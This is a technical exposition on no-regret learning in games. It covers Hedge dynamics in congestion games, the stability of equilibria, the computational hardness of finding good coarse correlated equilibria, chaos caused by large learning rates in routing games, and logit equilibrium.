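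Suppose two players each choose between bins A and B, and each player's cost is half the number of players in their bin. If both players choose each bin with probability 1/2, they are at a Nash equilibrium with a social cost of 1.5, while the optimum is 1. This equilibrium is not weakly stable, because if one player settles on A, the other's cost is 1 in A and 1/2 in B.

To see why Hedge moves away from it, let the players' probabilities of choosing A be 1/2 + x and 1/2 + y. The expected potential is then

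E[Φ] = 5/4 + xy.

The first player's expected cost is higher in A than in B by y, so in each round Hedge changes x by about −ηy/4. Similarly, y changes by about −ηx/4. The difference x − y therefore grows by a factor of 1 + η/4 per round, while the sum x + y shrinks. With η = 0.043, a small difference between the players grows tenfold in about 215 rounds, and the players eventually choose different bins.

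*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives a general reason for this instability. When players randomise independently, the expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so it has no curvature when only one player's probabilities change. The curvatures along perpendicular directions therefore add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, the potential curves downwards in some direction, and learners who reduce the potential move away from the equilibrium.

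Mixed equilibria can be weakly stable when there are exact ties, such as when a player is indifferent between two equally fast roads that nobody else uses. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the costs of the resources are drawn independently at random, then with probability one there are no such ties and every weakly stable equilibrium is pure.

All weakly stable equilibria of the six-resource game are optimal, even though the game has ties (a player who is alone on a resource could move to an empty one without changing their cost). Suppose two players both sometimes use resource 2. If one of them always used it, the other's cost there would be at least 2, which is above their average of 3/2 over all six resources, so they would avoid it. Both must therefore randomise. But if one then settled on resource 2, its cost to the other would rise above that of their alternatives, so the equilibrium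 would not be weakly stable. Players at a weakly stable equilibrium therefore never share a resource, and the social cost is 4, compared with 6 at the worst CCE.

The improvement can be larger when social cost is the number of players on the busiest link. In the earlier example with 100 players and 100 identical links, a CCE had a social cost of 10. At every pure equilibrium, each player has their own link, so the social cost is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues note that load-balancing games of this kind have correlated equilibria that are exponentially worse than any mixed Nash equilibrium.

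Players need some asymmetry to leave a mixed equilibrium. If the two players in the bin example start with identical probabilities and respond to expected costs, their probabilities x and y stay equal, and with small steps they approach the mixed equilibrium. If they respond instead to the costs of the actions they draw, chance soon makes their probabilities differ, so a little noise helps them reach a better equilibrium.

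The feedback players receive also affects which equilibrium they reach. *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* (2016) describes another result by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which load-balancing players who learn from a shared bulletin board converge to mixed equilibria that spread their choices quite evenly.

### A rule that tolerates larger steps

Hedge can cycle when its steps are large, but a linear variant of it does not cycle in congestion games. The variant multiplies an action's probability by 1 − ηc instead of exp(−ηc), where η is the player's learning rate and c is the action's expected cost, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that the expected potential falls in every round until play reaches a fixed point. Players may use different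 learning rates, as long as 1 − ηc stays positive for every possible cost. If every action starts with positive probability, play converges to the set of Nash equilibria.

In the bin example, when both players start with the same probability of choosing A, the linear rule never overshoots 1/2, even as η approaches 1 and the rule takes them there in a single step. Regret per round tends to zero because play converges to equilibrium. A fixed learning rate would not guarantee this against arbitrary opponents.

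The falling potential also limits social cost, because the social cost in affine congestion games is always between one and two times the potential. If the expected potential never rises, the expected social cost never exceeds twice its initial value. But the linear rule may still converge to a poor equilibrium. From a symmetric start, the two players in the bin example reach the mixed equilibrium, which has 3/2 times the optimal cost.

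### Worst-case equilibria that repel learners

The general bound of 5/2 for affine congestion games is no lower for pure equilibria, because the three-player example given earlier reaches it at a pure equilibrium. Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden (2010) find that, under mild conditions on the cost functions, the worst-case price of anarchy across weighted congestion games, where some players add more to congestion than others, is also the same for pure equilibria as for CCEs. Proving a better bound for learners would therefore require showing that they avoid some of the pure equilibria too.

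*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that learners rarely reach the pure equilibria that make these bounds tight. The standard examples reach the bound exactly by making every player indifferent between their equilibrium action and their action in the optimum, and this indifference makes the equilibria unstable.

In the three-player example, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the players' probabilities of choosing their first option, which is the optimal one. The expected potential is

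E[Φ] = 12 − 2(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃).

At the bad equilibrium, all three players choose their first option with probability zero, and the potential has its maximum value of 12. A player's loss from the first option is smaller than from the second by twice the sum of the other players' probabilities of choosing their first options. If every player starts with a positive probability of choosing the first option, Hedge with small steps moves them all towards the optimum.

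The escape can be slow, however, because the incentive to leave almost vanishes near the equilibrium. Suppose costs are divided by 6 to lie between 0 and 1, and η = 0.043. Players who start with a probability of 0.01 take about 3,600 rounds to reach 1/2, and those who start at 0.001 take about 35,000. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the second group would stay near the worst equilibrium throughout, with a regret of less than 0.001 per round.

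The theorem covers standard examples in which the equilibrium meets the smoothness bound exactly. It also makes assumptions about the learners:

- The equilibrium is unstable under continuous dynamics in which the potential always falls outside the set of equilibria. Large discrete steps can violate this condition.
- The set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium has probability zero under smooth dynamics whose underlying geometry remains regular at the boundary, where some actions have zero probability. The continuous-time version of Hedge does not meet this condition, because its geometry becomes singular there.

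A small change in costs can make the bad equilibrium attract nearby play. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that it would then attract play from only a negligible set of starting points. We can check this in the three-player game by adding a fixed cost δ to each player's first option. The second option is then strictly better for a player when the other two also choose their second option. If all three players start with the same probability of choosing their first option, they return to the bad equilibrium when that probability is below δ/4.

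| Added cost δ | Social cost at the bad equilibrium, relative to the optimum | Starting probabilities that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | only 0 |
| 0.04 | 2.45 | below 1% |
| 0.4 | 2.08 | below 10% |
| 1 | 1.67 | below 25% |

The argument is therefore convincing for equilibria very close to the limit of 5/2, but weaker for moderately bad ones. Learners that start with a strong preference for the second option could still end up at twice the optimal cost.

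Another approach is to average over starting points. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* analyses a family of two-player games in which the worse of two pure equilibria costs w times as much as the better one, for any w > 1. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the expected final cost is at most twice the optimum, however large w is. But subtracting a constant from every cost can make the average ratio arbitrarily high, as with the ordinary price of anarchy.

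### Welfare above the smoothness bound

In potential games, learners can reduce a common function, but most games have none. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) shows that a particular algorithm can still do better than the smoothness bound. Its results use payoffs, so higher social welfare is better.

The algorithm, clairvoyant gradient descent, has each player respond to the mixed strategies that the others are about to play. If xᵢ is player i's strategy from the previous round, the players look for new strategies w such that each wᵢ maximizes

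η × (player i's expected payoff from wᵢ against w₋ᵢ) − ½‖wᵢ − xᵢ‖².

The second term discourages large changes. If η is less than 1/L, the players can find w by repeatedly recalculating their responses, because each repetition brings them closer to a solution. Here L measures how quickly the payoffs of a player's actions change with the others' strategies. The number of repetitions needed in each round grows only with log T.

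A player's best-response gap is how much they could gain in a single round by switching to their best response. Anagnostides and Sandholm prove that each player's total regret satisfies

total regret ≤ α − γ Σₜ (gap in round t)²,

where α and γ are positive constants. A player with large gaps in many rounds therefore has negative regret, and negative regret raises the smoothness guarantee for average welfare. For any threshold ε, there are two possibilities:

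- In some round, every player's gap is at most ε. Their strategies are then an ε-Nash equilibrium, so welfare in that round is at least that of the worst ε-Nash equilibrium.
- In every round, at least one player's gap exceeds ε. The sum of the regrets then falls by at least γε² per round, apart from a constant, so average welfare rises above the smoothness bound by an amount proportional to ε².

Welfare therefore exceeds the smoothness bound if, for some ε > 0, every ε-Nash equilibrium has welfare above the bound. This condition fails if a Nash equilibrium has welfare equal to the bound. Anagnostides and Sandholm expect the condition to hold in many games, because the smoothness bound applies to a much larger set of distributions than the set of Nash equilibria. Their experiments with random games support this.

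The guaranteed gain is very small. In the second case it is

ε² / (16(1 + μ)LD²),

where D is the diameter of the set of joint strategies. Consider a game with two players, two actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and μ = 1. Then D² = 4, and a general bound gives L = 4. With ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 1.6 million rounds and guarantees a gain of only 0.00002. The history is also an approximate CCE, with an error of about 0.00004 after that many rounds.

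The theorem guarantees this welfare in at least one round, and a stronger version covers the average over most rounds. Anagnostides and Sandholm leave open whether an efficient algorithm can always find a CCE with at least the welfare that the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria guarantees. They also do not know whether their theorem holds for optimistic gradient descent, which uses the last round's payoffs as its prediction for the next round.

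The same reasoning can show that players converge to Nash equilibria. If the smoothness bound equals the optimal welfare, as it does in two-player constant-sum games, welfare cannot exceed the bound, so the sum of the players' regrets cannot be negative. If the players use optimistic gradient descent, their best-response gaps must then shrink, and they reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

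Nash equilibria can be hard to compute even when all of them maximize welfare. In a three-player constant-sum game, every outcome has the same welfare, so every Nash equilibrium is optimal. But no polynomial-time algorithm finds a close approximation to a Nash equilibrium in every such game unless PPAD, a class of search problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, is contained in P.

### When better than the worst is hard to find

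A game with thirty players and three actions each has about 200 trillion outcomes, too many to list in practice. Many large games have much shorter descriptions. A congestion game, for example, can be described by each player's options and each resource's cost function. *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (Barman and Ligett, 2015) proves that in games with such succinct descriptions, it is NP-hard to find a CCE with higher welfare than the worst one. An efficient algorithm exists only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

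The proof starts from a game with k players in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any outcome has a welfare of at least K. Each player receives an extra action b, and the payoffs change as follows:

- If nobody plays b, the players share the original welfare equally.
- If exactly one player plays b, that player gets K/k and the others get 0.
- If several players play b, each of them gets v/k and the others get 0, where v is at least K/k but less than K.

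If everyone plays b, nobody gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium with welfare v. No CCE has lower welfare, because any player can get at least v/k by always playing b.

Now suppose some CCE has welfare above v. Every outcome in which anyone plays b has welfare at most v, so the CCE must put some probability on the original outcomes. When anyone plays b, each player does at least as well from b as from any other action. In a CCE no player can gain on average by committing to b, so the original outcomes must give each player at least K/k on average. At least one of these outcomes must then have welfare K or more. Conversely, if such an outcome exists, the best original outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the new game. Finding a better CCE would therefore solve the original problem.

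Ordinary learning can reach the worst CCE in these games. Suppose ten players have two original actions each, with K = 5 and v = 0.5. Hedge players start with equal weights on all three actions. An original action yields a payoff only if none of the other nine players chooses b. The probability of this is (2/3)⁹, or about 2.6%, so the action's expected payoff is at most 0.026. Playing b always yields at least 0.05. As the players shift towards b, the expected payoffs of the original actions fall further, and welfare approaches 0.5 even if the game has an equilibrium with a welfare of 5 or more.

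This is also a potential game, and everyone playing b is a strict pure equilibrium. Stability therefore does not exclude the worst CCE here, although it did in the six-resource game. The result does not contradict Anagnostides and Sandholm, because their guarantee never exceeds the welfare of the worst approximate Nash equilibrium.

The problem remains hard even when some regret is allowed. Barman and Ligett show that, in games with k players, it is hard to find a CCE with an error of 1/(2k³) whose welfare is at least 1 + 1/k times that of the worst exact CCE, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient randomised algorithms. With ten players, this means an error of 0.0005 and welfare at least 10% above that of the worst exact CCE. Hedge players with three actions can guarantee that error after about 2.2 million rounds, but they have no comparable guarantee of higher welfare.

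In small games, a linear program can find the best CCE. It has one variable for the probability of each outcome, one inequality for each fixed action a player could switch to, and one equation making the probabilities add up to 1. For Chicken, the program has four variables and four inequalities, and its solution is the mediator's distribution, with a total payoff of 10.5. The method works for any number of players, but the game with thirty players would need about 200 trillion variables. Some best CCE of that game gives positive probability to at most 91 outcomes, so the difficulty is in finding those outcomes.

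### How many rounds a good equilibrium takes

In two-player games, the best CCE is easy to compute, but learners may still need many rounds to produce it. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proves lower bounds on the number of rounds, and these apply even if the players know the whole game and coordinate fully.

The players randomise independently in each round, so their history after T rounds is a mixture of T product distributions. A single product distribution can be a CCE only if it is a Nash equilibrium, so in Chicken it gives a total payoff of at most 9.33. A mixture of two can reproduce the mediator's 10.5. One distribution has weight 3/4, and in it the first player yields and the second yields with probability 2/3. The other has weight 1/4, and in it the first player dares and the second yields. In a game with n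 actions per player, n product distributions are always enough, one for each action of the first player.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that mixtures of far fewer distributions are hard to optimize. The proof uses cliques, which are groups of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. An algorithm that found a nearly optimal CCE from T product distributions could find a clique at least 1/(2T) as large as the largest one. For any fixed δ > 0, it is NP-hard to approximate the largest clique in a network of n nodes to within a factor of n^(1−δ). Unless P = NP, efficient learners therefore need roughly n rounds to guarantee close to the best welfare in every game.

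The bound applies when the errors in regret and welfare both shrink as n⁻ᶜ, for some constant c that the main theorem does not specify. If c is at least 1/2, Hedge's regret guarantee already requires more than n rounds in large games, so the lower bound adds little for Hedge, though it matters more for faster algorithms.

For larger errors, Anagnostides and colleagues use the planted clique conjecture, which holds that cliques hidden in random networks are hard to find unless they are very large. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If it is true, then for fixed T and fixed, sufficiently small permitted errors, finding a nearly optimal mixture of T distributions takes at least n^(c log n) computing steps for some c > 0. This is a lower bound on computing time for a given number of rounds.

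### Adding a coordinator

A coordinator can choose among equilibria directly if the game has enough structure. Barman and Ligett give an efficient method for aggregative games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as total output in a market. The method tracks the average regrets and the average shortfall in welfare, and in each step it chooses an outcome that offsets any averages that are too high. With k players and m actions each, it finds an ε-correlated equilibrium whose welfare is within ε of the best correlated equilibrium's, and it takes a number of steps proportional to k²m⁴/ε².

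*Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas, 2026) extends this kind of selection to mean-field games, which approximate games with very many similar players. Each player responds to the population's distribution but cannot change it alone. Such a game may have infinitely many CCEs even when it has only one Nash equilibrium. A moderator takes the mediator's role and draws a random plan for the whole population.

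Campi and colleagues write the moderator's problem as an infinite-dimensional linear program and prove that it has a solution. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Change the distribution of recommendations to improve the moderator's objective, minus a penalty for the players' regret.
2. Raise the penalty rate if regret is positive, and lower it if regret is negative.

In Chicken, if both players always yield, the total payoff is 12, but each has a regret of 1 because daring would have earned them 1 more. With a penalty of 0.5 per unit of each player's regret, this outcome is worth 11 to the moderator, more than the 10.5 from the best CCE. With a penalty of 0.8, it is worth only 10.4. Always yielding and the best CCE are worth the same at the critical rate of 0.75. If each player accepts a regret of up to 0.1, the moderator can raise the total payoff to 0.15 above that of the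 best CCE.

The algorithm's averaged error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of iterations. The proof assumes that the best deviation is unique and that players affect each other only through certain population averages. Campi and colleagues implement the method by approximating the recommendations with neural networks. They tested this version on a simple flocking model and on a game about cutting emissions, where correlated recommendations led to outcomes between Nash behaviour and closer coordination.

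The moderator's objective may differ from the players', so the selected CCE has the highest social welfare only if the moderator chooses to maximize social welfare.

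## When large learning steps cause oscillation and raise costs

In congestion games, Hedge players with small enough learning rates usually settle at an equilibrium. With larger learning rates they can overshoot it in every round, because all the drivers leave a crowded road at once and crowd the other one. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses this in a game with two roads whose only equilibrium is also the optimum. The average cost can still approach twice the optimal cost. A higher learning rate makes Hedge less noisy, and these drivers do badly because their choices are not random enough.

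### Two roads and one parameter

Suppose so many drivers choose between two roads each day that no single driver affects the traffic. Total demand is N, and a fraction x of it uses road one. The cost of each road, such as its travel time, is proportional to its traffic: αNx on road one and βN(1 − x) on road two. We can choose the unit of cost so that α + β = 1. The two costs are then equal when x = β, so the equilibrium share of road one is b = β. The social cost is

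C(x) = αN²x² + βN²(1 − x)² = N²[b(1 − b) + (x − b)²].

This is lowest at x = b, so the equilibrium is optimal and the price of anarchy is 1.

All drivers start with the same probability of choosing road one and use Hedge with the same fixed learning rate η. (Chotibut and colleagues use a parameter ε, with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)).) After each day, Hedge multiplies each road's weight by exp(−η × cost), so the odds of choosing road one change by a factor of

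exp(−η[αNx − βN(1 − x)]) = exp(−ηN(x − b)).

Writing a = ηN, the share on the next day is

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))).

Equivalently, the log odds of road one, ln(x/(1 − x)), fall by a(x − b) each day. Demand and the learning rate matter only through their product a. Doubling the number of drivers doubles every cost, which has the same effect on their choices as doubling η.

### Where the equilibrium loses stability

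If x differs from b by a small amount d, the difference on the next day is about (1 − ab(1 − b))·d. When this factor is between 0 and 1, traffic approaches the equilibrium steadily. When it is between −1 and 0, traffic alternates between too much and too little on road one, but by less each day. Below −1 the swings grow. The equilibrium therefore loses stability at

a = 2/(b(1 − b)).

This threshold is 8 for an even split, about 9.5 when b = 0.3, and about 22 when b = 0.1. With an even split and a = 4, the factor is zero, so drivers correct a small imbalance almost completely in a day. At a = 10, a small imbalance switches roads each day and initially grows by a factor of 1.5 each time.

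Moderate reactions are enough to reach the threshold. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes at an even equilibrium, so N = 120 in these units. At a = 8, η is 0.067 per minute, and a road that was ten minutes faster today has about twice the odds of being chosen tomorrow.

For an even split, Chotibut and colleagues prove that traffic converges to the equilibrium from every mixed starting point when a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle in which the roads take turns being crowded. Let the two shares be (1 + y)/2 and (1 − y)/2, where y is the size of the swing. The log odds have to go from 2·artanh(y) to −2·artanh(y) in one day, and the update lowers them by ay/2. Setting these changes equal gives

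artanh(y)/y = a/8.

The left-hand side is greater than 1 for every positive y, so the cycle exists only when a is greater than 8.

### What the swings cost

Let V be the long-run average of (x − b)². Dividing the average social cost by the optimum, N²b(1 − b), gives

average cost / optimum = 1 + V/(b(1 − b)).

In the two-day cycle with an even split, V = y²/4, so the ratio is 1 + y².

| a | Share of drivers on the busier road | Average cost relative to the optimum |
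|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 78% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 86% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 93% | 1.74 |
| 16 | 98% | 1.92 |
| 20 | 99% | 1.97 |

The cost starts rising abruptly just above the threshold, where each extra unit of *a* adds about 0.375 to the ratio. As *a* grows further, nearly all drivers use the same road each day and the ratio approaches 2.

The average traffic gives no sign of the problem. Adding up the daily changes in log odds over T days gives

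(final log odds) − (initial log odds) = −a Σₜ (xₜ − b).

Chotibut and colleagues show that the share on road one eventually stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so the left-hand side is bounded. Dividing by aT shows that the average share converges to b, whether or not the traffic settles. Because costs are linear, the average cost of each road also converges to its equilibrium value, Nb(1 − b).

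A driver who always used the same road would have paid this equilibrium cost on average. The actual drivers pay N[b(1 − b) + V], so their average regret is

regret per day = N·V.

In the example with a 30-minute trip, suppose η is high enough that a = 16. Each day one road takes about 59 minutes and the other about one minute. Both roads average 30 minutes over time, so a driver who never switched would also average 30. But 98% of drivers are on the slow road each day, so the average trip takes 57.5 minutes. Someone who recorded only the average traffic on each road would conclude that the drivers were at equilibrium. The oscillation continues under Hedge because the two roads' total travel times stay nearly equal, so the latest day's times determine which road has the lower total.

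### Chaos on unequal roads

With an even split, the effect of a crowded day exactly cancels that of an empty one, and the cycle repeats. On unequal roads the two effects differ. If b = 0.3 and a = 30, a day when nearly everyone uses road one lowers its log odds by about a(1 − b) = 21, but a day when it is nearly empty raises them by only ab = 9. Road one can therefore stay nearly empty for several days, and the timing and size of the next crowd depend on exactly how large the last one was.

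If 20% of drivers start on road one, the share rises to 83% after one day, falls to almost nothing after two, and recovers to only 0.4% after three. Because the daily update is a continuous map on an interval, and the share is above its starting value after one day but below it after three, some other starting share must repeat exactly every three days. Theorems by Sharkovsky and by Li and Yorke then imply cycles of every length, as well as chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that this happens for every uneven split once a is large enough.

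Chaos here means Li-Yorke chaos. For any two starting shares in some uncountable set, the traffic patterns repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart. Chotibut and colleagues also label each day as near equilibrium, too crowded on road one, or too crowded on road two. The number of different label sequences grows exponentially with the number of days.

Even when these theorems apply, the chaotic starting points may have zero probability, and nearly all others may lead to an ordinary cycle. In simulations with b = 0.7, traffic first follows a two-day cycle as a increases, then a four-day cycle, and eventually a chaotic pattern. Near b = 0.61, two cycles with different average costs can exist at the same value of a, so the cost depends on where the drivers start. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) studies the same map through natural measures,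 which describe how often traffic takes each value in the long run.

The identities for cost and regret still apply to chaotic traffic whenever the long-run average V exists. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean b has a variance of at most b(1 − b), so these identities imply that the average cost with two linear roads is at most twice the optimum. The cost on a single day can be higher, and would be 3.3 times the optimum if everyone used road one when b = 0.3.

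Chotibut and colleagues prove that with three or more roads and linear costs, chaos still occurs at high enough demand, even if all the roads are identical. The average traffic on each road converges to its equilibrium value, though.

### Why the welfare guarantee still holds

No theorem about no-regret learning is violated, because these drivers have high regret. In fact, the smoothness guarantee is exact in this game. Suppose traffic stays at x while each driver in turn considers their part in the optimum. The sum of the resulting costs is

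N[b·αNx + (1 − b)·βN(1 − x)] = N²b(1 − b),

which equals the optimal social cost. The smoothness inequality therefore holds with λ = 1 and μ = 0, and the guarantee limits the average social cost to the optimum plus the drivers' total regret. Each unit of demand has a regret of N·V, so total regret is N²V. This is precisely the amount by which the average cost exceeds the optimum.

The learning rate is also higher than standard regret bounds recommend. If we rescale costs so that the worst possible cost is 1, instability requires η > 2/min(b, 1 − b), which is at least 4. For two actions and T rounds, the recommended rate is √(8 ln 2 / T), which is always below 2.4.

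Chotibut and colleagues argue that the guarantee drivers get by reducing their learning rates over time can take too long to matter. Its error is proportional to the worst possible cost, which in a city would be the travel time if every driver chose the same road. Rescaling costs to lie between 0 and 1 makes the error look small only because one unit now represents that very long travel time.

On two identical linear roads, Hedge's standard bound guarantees regret below 1% of the equilibrium cost only after about 14,000 days, or 38 years. With m identical roads and costs that grow as the p-th power of traffic, the worst cost is mᵖ times the equilibrium cost, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* notes that the time required grows as m²ᵖ.

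But actual learning can be much faster than the guarantee. At the learning rate recommended for 14,000 days, a = 0.04 and a small imbalance between the two roads shrinks by about 1% per day, halving in about 70 days. The slow bound therefore does not show that cautious drivers would suffer decades of congestion.

A stronger reply is that people may not learn so cautiously. If the learning rate keeps falling towards zero, drivers eventually stop reacting to traffic, which Chotibut and colleagues consider an artificial model of human behaviour. If drivers instead react to each minute of delay in a fixed way, the value of *a* rises with demand, and a stable road system can become unstable as the population grows.

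Instability can persist with falling learning rates if demand grows fast enough. When η falls as 1/√t, demand growth proportional to √t is enough, because the product of the two then stays above the threshold. This growth is slower than linear, but demand would still have to increase tenfold between day 100 and day 10,000. The argument is mathematically valid, but commuting demand is unlikely to keep growing at this rate for long.

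Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. Hedge and a version of it for players who see only their own payoffs both failed to reach equilibrium and did worse than a simple greedy rule. But the researchers who ran them blamed slow stabilisation, which, unlike overshooting, calls for faster learning.

### Players who differ

The basic model assumes that all drivers start with the same probability of choosing road one. If they start with different probabilities, Hedge preserves some of that variety. Everyone faces the same costs, so each driver's log odds change by the same amount every day. That change shifts the choice probabilities of drivers with strong habits less than those of undecided drivers.

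This makes the equilibrium more stable. If driver i chooses road one with probability xᵢ at equilibrium, the threshold becomes 2 divided by the average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ). When every driver uses each of two identical roads half the time, this average is 1/4 and the threshold is 8. Traffic is also split evenly if half the drivers use road one 90% of the time and the other half use it 10% of the time, but the average is then 0.09 and the threshold is about 22.

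Even when learners differ from one another, their behavior can be unstable at some levels of demand. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* cites work from 2025 showing that chaos also arises among groups with different learning rates and starting points. In Chotibut and colleagues' model with two such groups, the combined traffic on road one still averages b.

With finitely many players, the common starting point matters more. Palaiopanos and colleagues study the two-player bin game from the previous section, with roads instead of bins. If both players use Hedge with η = 10 and start with the same probabilities, their behaviour follows the map above with a = 10 and b = 1/2. From almost every common starting point, each player's probability of choosing road one ends up alternating between about 86% and 14%. The expected social cost is then 1.75, compared with 1.5 at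 the mixed equilibrium and 1 at the optimum. Palaiopanos and colleagues also find chaos with η = 40 when one road costs 1.4 times as much per user as the other.

Any small difference between the two players ends the cycle, just as it moves them away from the mixed equilibrium when steps are small. In the example with η = 10, the difference in their log odds grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round during the cycle, so a difference of one part in a million becomes large within about 20 rounds. The players then settle on different roads. Palaiopanos and colleagues acknowledge that their examples depend on the symmetric start and leave open whether such behaviour is typical in larger games.

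A larger population takes longer to separate because each player has less influence on the others. With 100 players and the same a, small differences in log odds grow by only about 1.25% per round, so the swings can last for more than a thousand rounds. With N players and two identical linear roads, the cost of the worst equilibrium is 1 + 1/N times the optimum, so it gets closer to the optimum as N grows. But at a fixed learning rate, a larger population is more likely to overshoot the equilibria.

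### Steeper congestion costs

The limit of twice the optimum applies to linear costs. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* considers two identical roads whose cost grows as the p-th power of traffic. If all N drivers use the same road, each has a cost of Nᵖ instead of (N/2)ᵖ, so the social cost is 2ᵖ times the optimum. The paper proves that when the learning rate exceeds a threshold, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle, whose social cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum as the learning rate grows.

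Let r be the learning rate multiplied by the cost of a road that everyone uses. (For linear costs, r = a/2.) The equilibrium is stable, at least against small disturbances, when

r < 2ᵖ⁺¹/p.

This threshold is high for large p because the worst possible cost is 2ᵖ times the equilibrium cost. Stability requires η times the equilibrium cost to be below 2/p, so for a given equilibrium cost, drivers must be less sensitive as p grows. If the trip takes 30 minutes at equilibrium and p = 4, traffic becomes unstable when a ten-minute advantage raises the odds of choosing a road by about 18%. With linear costs, the odds would have to almost double.

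The transition can also be more sudden than with linear costs. If σ is the share on the emptier road, the paper's condition for a two-day cycle is

r = 2 ln((1 − σ)/σ) / ((1 − σ)ᵖ − σᵖ).

For p = 4, the equilibrium loses stability at r = 8. The cycle at that point has about 97% of drivers on one road and costs about 14 times the optimum. The condition also has solutions for r between about 6.6 and 8, where the equilibrium is still stable. There, drivers who start near the equilibrium return to it, but a large enough disturbance can start a lasting cycle.

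By comparison, the price of anarchy for a continuum of drivers grows only in proportion to p/ln p. For p = 4, it is about 2.15 over all road networks and 1 in this network, while the cost of the cycle can reach 16 times the optimum.

A designer could choose the learning rate that corrects small imbalances fastest, which is half the threshold. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that this requires precise knowledge of total demand and the cost function, which independent drivers do not have. Small errors matter when costs are steep. With p = 4, a 19% increase in demand doubles r and takes the system from the fastest rate to the threshold, but a designer who knows only an upper limit on demand can choose a safe rate by accepting slower adjustment.

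Gradient descent can also overshoot. It moves traffic towards the lower-cost road by an amount proportional to the difference in cost. In an example from the same paper, one road has a constant cost, and the cost of the other becomes much higher once more than 70% of drivers use it. The share of drivers on the second road can then cycle through 10%, 70% and 90% over three days, which again implies chaos. The average cost over the cycle is 26% higher than at the equilibrium.

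### When a higher learning rate lowers the cost

With two identical linear roads, the average cost never falls as the learning rate rises. In other cases, Metaxas and Sapsis (2026) find in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* that the excess cost can rise and fall repeatedly as the rate increases.

They add the risk of a rare disaster, such as a serious accident, to one of the roads. Drivers share a belief about this risk, which rises with the road's traffic and changes gradually:

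new belief = (1 − k) × old belief + k × current risk signal.

When drivers apply Hedge, they add a multiple of the belief to the road's cost. Average traffic still converges to its equilibrium value. The excess cost over staying at this equilibrium again equals the variance of traffic in suitable units, so one can measure it directly from simulated traffic.

In the paper's main example, where b = 0.3 and k = 0.865, a three-day cycle appears at values of a for which the equilibrium is still stable, so the drivers' starting point determines whether they incur any excess cost. According to the paper's stability formula, the equilibrium remains stable until a reaches about 18.4. As a increases, the cycle repeatedly doubles in length and then becomes chaotic.

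While traffic follows a regular cycle, the excess cost changes continuously with a. Once traffic becomes chaotic, the cost jumps at some values of a and falls over some ranges, but it generally stays near the highest levels reached by the regular cycles. Slightly faster learning can therefore lower the average cost, but a driver or planner could hardly predict at which values of a this would happen. Metaxas and Sapsis found this pattern by simulating one set of risk parameters, and their plot of excess cost follows only one of several groups of cycles and chaotic patterns. In their model, traffic can become regular again at high learning rates, whereas the basic two-road map with an uneven split always has chaotic paths once a is large enough.

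## When the noise never fades

Hedge players become less random as a game goes on, even if their learning rate η never changes. After t rounds, a Hedge player chooses as if by logit response to each action's average past payoff, at temperature 1/(ηt), which falls towards zero. Other learners never become less random, because they respond to current payoffs at a fixed temperature τ. Their regret may not vanish however long they play, and their welfare depends on τ. The analysis below uses payoffs, so higher welfare is better, except in the congestion examples, which use costs.

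### Logit equilibrium

Suppose a player has n actions, and action a has an expected payoff of u(a) given how the others behave. Logit response chooses it with probability

p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ).

The player nearly always chooses the best response when the temperature τ is close to zero, and chooses almost uniformly at random when τ is very large. Many papers use the inverse noise β = 1/τ instead. As with Hedge's learning rate, a temperature can only be interpreted relative to the unit of the payoffs.

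In a logit equilibrium, the players randomise independently, and each player's mixed strategy is a logit response to the others' strategies. It is a special case of the quantal response equilibrium, which *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) credits to McKelvey and Palfrey (1995). In a quantal response equilibrium, each player adds random noise to the true payoffs and picks the action with the highest noisy payoff. Gumbel noise gives the logit formula, for the same reason that it makes FTPL equivalent to Hedge.

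A logit response is never far from the best response. Taking logarithms of the formula gives u(a) = τ ln p(a) + τ ln Z. Averaging over the player's own choices then gives

expected payoff = τ ln Z − τH,

where H = −Σ_a p(a) ln p(a) is the entropy of the choices, which lies between 0 and ln n. Since Z includes the term for the best action, τ ln Z is at least the highest payoff. Therefore

highest payoff − expected payoff ≤ τH ≤ τ ln n.

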